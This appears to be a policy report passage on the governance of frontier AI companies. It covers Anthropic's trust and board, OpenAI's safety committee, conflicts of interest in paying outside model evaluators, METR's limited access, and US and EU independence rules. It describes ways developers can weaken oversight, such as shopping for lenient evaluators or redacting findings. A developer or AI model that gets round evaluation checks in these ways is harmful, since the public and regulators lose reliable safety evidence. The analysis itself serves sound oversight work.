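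Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of them could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's agreement to convert its share into an ordinary one, and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Since the listing, the founders and employees can reportedly overrule the trust if they act together.

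A way to override the trust is useful because trustees choose their own successors. Without it, nobody could stop a foolish or captured group of trustees from damaging the company. But founders and employees have more money at stake than almost anyone else. If they could overrule the trust in a dispute over a dangerous but profitable model, the trust would be weakest when its independence mattered most. Requiring the consent of a disinterested group as well, such as a court or a panel of outside experts, would avoid this.

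The trustees are accomplished people with reputations to protect, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they will often depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. A fifth seat was empty in October.

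The directors they choose have a similar difficulty. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that in October the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry where companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a product. KSL also reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which listed companies must normally fill with independent directors.

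Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have reversed any safety decision. In February 2026 the company's board, which disinterested trustees had helped choose, unanimously approved ending its pledge to pause. Either the board members found the reasons convincing or the trust had too little influence to matter, and outsiders can't tell which.

### The limits of formal control

Weiss gives two general reasons to doubt that structures like this protect the public. The first is that people who supply a company with money, computing power or knowledge can put pressure on its directors, however the charter assigns formal votes. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail, especially if she thinks less careful developers would take its place.

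OpenAI's board had complete formal control in November 2023 and still reinstated Sam Altman within days of dismissing him. Anthropic's trust might be better able to resist pressure from investors, because the company has enough cash to survive for some time without new funding. The trust would be in a much weaker position against the staff. If its directors replaced Amodei over a release and most of the researchers threatened to leave with him, the directors could be left without a working company, even though they had the votes to replace him.

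Weiss's second reason is that outsiders know less about the product than the founders do. Harmful decisions can come from failing to notice a danger as well as from a conflict of interest, so a remedy for conflicts of interest can make missed dangers more likely. How much this matters depends on what the outsiders decide. They need deep expertise to work out from raw data whether a model could help to build a weapon, but much less to decide whether a company should wait for its own safety team to finish.

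Weiss also argues that unusual structures may put off investors and talented staff, which could deprive society of useful and responsible innovation. Anthropic's history doesn't support this fear. It raised more than $200 billion, including the proceeds of its listing, with a publicly disclosed trust in place. But Anthropic was growing extraordinarily fast, and a start-up less attractive to investors might not get such favourable terms.

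Weiss also thinks the legal advantages of a public benefit corporation are small. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion to put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. If that is right, the main obstacle to a cautious decision has seldom been the law, and changing a company's legal form will do little to remove it.

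### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left the committee that September, when it became a board oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee was given the power to delay a release until the company dealt with the committee's concerns. Altman's departure from the committee removed an obvious conflict of interest, since he had been helping to supervise his own decisions.

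The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, strengthened the committee in October 2025 as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business. It can order safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own capability thresholds would allow the release. Kolter may attend the business's board meetings but not serve as a director.

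Another condition requires the directors of OpenAI's business to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This resolves the conflict of obligation an executive faces when a safe decision would hurt creditors or investors, because she no longer has a duty to investors on these questions. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests.

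It will do less about bias. A director who wants to release a model can argue, without mentioning revenue, that a delay would give the lead to a more careless competitor. That sounds like a concern about the mission, and it may be one. She may even believe the argument because it's convenient. The attorneys general can read the meeting minutes, but they can't easily show that money influenced someone who never mentioned it.

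The committee also isn't entirely separate from the business. The foundation owned about 26% of the business after the restructuring, so the charity gains financially when a release succeeds. Most of the foundation's directors sat on both boards, and the Delaware conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two who did not. All but two directors could therefore still oversee safety for the charity while running the business that loses money when a release is delayed. A published record of when the committee had ordered safeguards or a halt, and what executives had wanted instead, would be much better evidence of its independence than its formal powers.

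### Who pays the outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can avoid the pressures inside a company, unless the company decides whether to hire it again. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's market for AI evaluations to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received the top rating and later collapsed.

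A developer that can choose among evaluators can try several and publish the most favourable report, which works like rerunning a noisy test until the model passes. The published report can mislead even if every evaluator is honest. Over time, strict evaluators would also lose business to lenient ones.

Kalkar and colleagues would make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. A law would require each company to pay fees into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex assessments. An administrator whom neither companies nor evaluators control would invite qualified organisations to bid, and each bidder would submit its test plan in advance. The company could object to the chosen evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise.

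The administrator would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of the findings. It would not pay a bonus for finding more failures, since that could create the opposite bias. A separate body would check a random sample of evaluations, and the fund would keep a reserve for repeating contested ones. Individual evaluators would not assess a company if they or a close relative owned shares in it. Evaluation firms could not sell companies advice on fixing the problems the evaluations found.

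The best evidence for this design is the Gujarat experiment, in which random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together cut false reports by about 80%. The proposal includes close equivalents of central payment and repeat measurements, but it would let the administrator choose evaluators by competition or rotation instead of at random. That makes sense when few organisations can do the work, but it gives the administrator some room for favouritism.

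The American precedents are less convincing. Public companies pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug regulation is a closer precedent, because companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines but have no say in who reviews them.

Independent payment doesn't protect reviewers from time pressure, which may also have affected drug reviews. Congress attached deadlines to the fees, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, time pressure can distort the judgement of reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on their decisions, so a fund for AI evaluations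 would also need to ensure that evaluators have enough time.

Excluding shareholders wouldn't remove every personal interest. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and that the two groups often share friends and ideas about AI risk. An evaluator with no shares may still hope for a job at the company. A rule against accepting one for a year or two after an evaluation would help. Shared ideas are harder to deal with, and could lead a whole field to underestimate some dangers and overestimate others.

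### What METR can see and publish

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so a developer can't punish it for a harsh report by cancelling a contract. It relies mainly on donations, although companies have given it free use of their models.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with privileges similar to an employee's. No law required this, so either company could still refuse access in the future. An evaluator that believes its presence makes the world safer has a respectable reason to avoid a dispute that might end its access, much as an auditor in Gujarat had a financial reason to please a factory's owners.

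The company also influences what outsiders learn. Anthropic withheld information about its models' architecture from METR's staff, and OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share. Both companies have real secrets to protect, but a reader can't tell whether a removed finding described a valuable design or a dangerous failure, and the developer has an incentive to define secrets too broadly.

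Kalkar and colleagues propose giving an oversight body the full report and the public a statement of the result and its limits, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes over access. Their plan would also let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. This rule may be the most useful, because a company that hid important information could no longer count on passing. METR or any other evaluator could adopt part of the plan now by always publishing how many findings a company had removed and the general subject of each.

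Anthropic's other arrangement, a September 2026 partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, involves a different business tie. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a joint business group with Anthropic to train its consultants on Claude and sell services based on it. Accenture's staff have experience of auditing large organisations and may be scrupulous, but the firm could lose far more than an evaluation fee if a bad report hurt Claude's sales. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, for a similar reason.

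### Independence rules in law

Several governments have begun to require or certify independent evaluations. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of American laws as of October 2026 and on the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Rule | What developers must do | What it requires of evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, in force as law since July 2026 | Large developers need an outside audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 | Competence and financial independence from the developers |
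| California SB 813, passed in September 2026 | Nothing; evaluation remains voluntary | Expertise, independence and documented methods, for those who want a state designation |
| California AB 1405, passed in September 2026 | Nothing | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed in May 2026 | Nothing; a pilot scheme is open to volunteers | State approval, for up to five organisations |
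| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | The largest developers would need an assessment every six months | A licence from the Department of Commerce |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Companies that sign must use outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions | Suitable qualifications and independence |

Illinois has the strongest of the American rules in force, because it requires audits by financially independent auditors. The rule's effect depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret "financially independent". If the phrase only prevents auditors from owning shares, a developer could still hire a lenient firm, pay it well and hire it again the next year. If it also covers dependence on fees, small firms with one large client would not qualify. The law names no authority to select or approve auditors, so it seems unlikely to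 stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

California's two laws address the supply of evaluators. They could help a customer or an insurer recognise a competent one, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to be evaluated. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, because those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. This makes a pass more valuable, which increases the pressure on evaluators to grant one.

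Someone also has to act on the findings, since in Gujarat the plants cut their pollution mainly where they expected a penalty. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would let the government intervene only after an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or biological weapon that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A high threshold limits political interference, but an evaluator might hesitate to make a finding that would trigger intervention. An evaluator who found a serious danger just below the threshold could do little except report it.

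The EU code is voluntary, but it has some force because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The code normally requires a developer to use independent evaluators, but the developer chooses them. It can go without them if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable. The first exception leaves an important judgement to the developer, which has a conflict of interest.

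The code also addresses the developer's own staff. Its signs of a healthy attitude to risk include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for the people who assess risks to do so without bias. It doesn't mention shares, so a signatory could pay its safety team mostly in stock that vests around the next launch and still argue that it complies.
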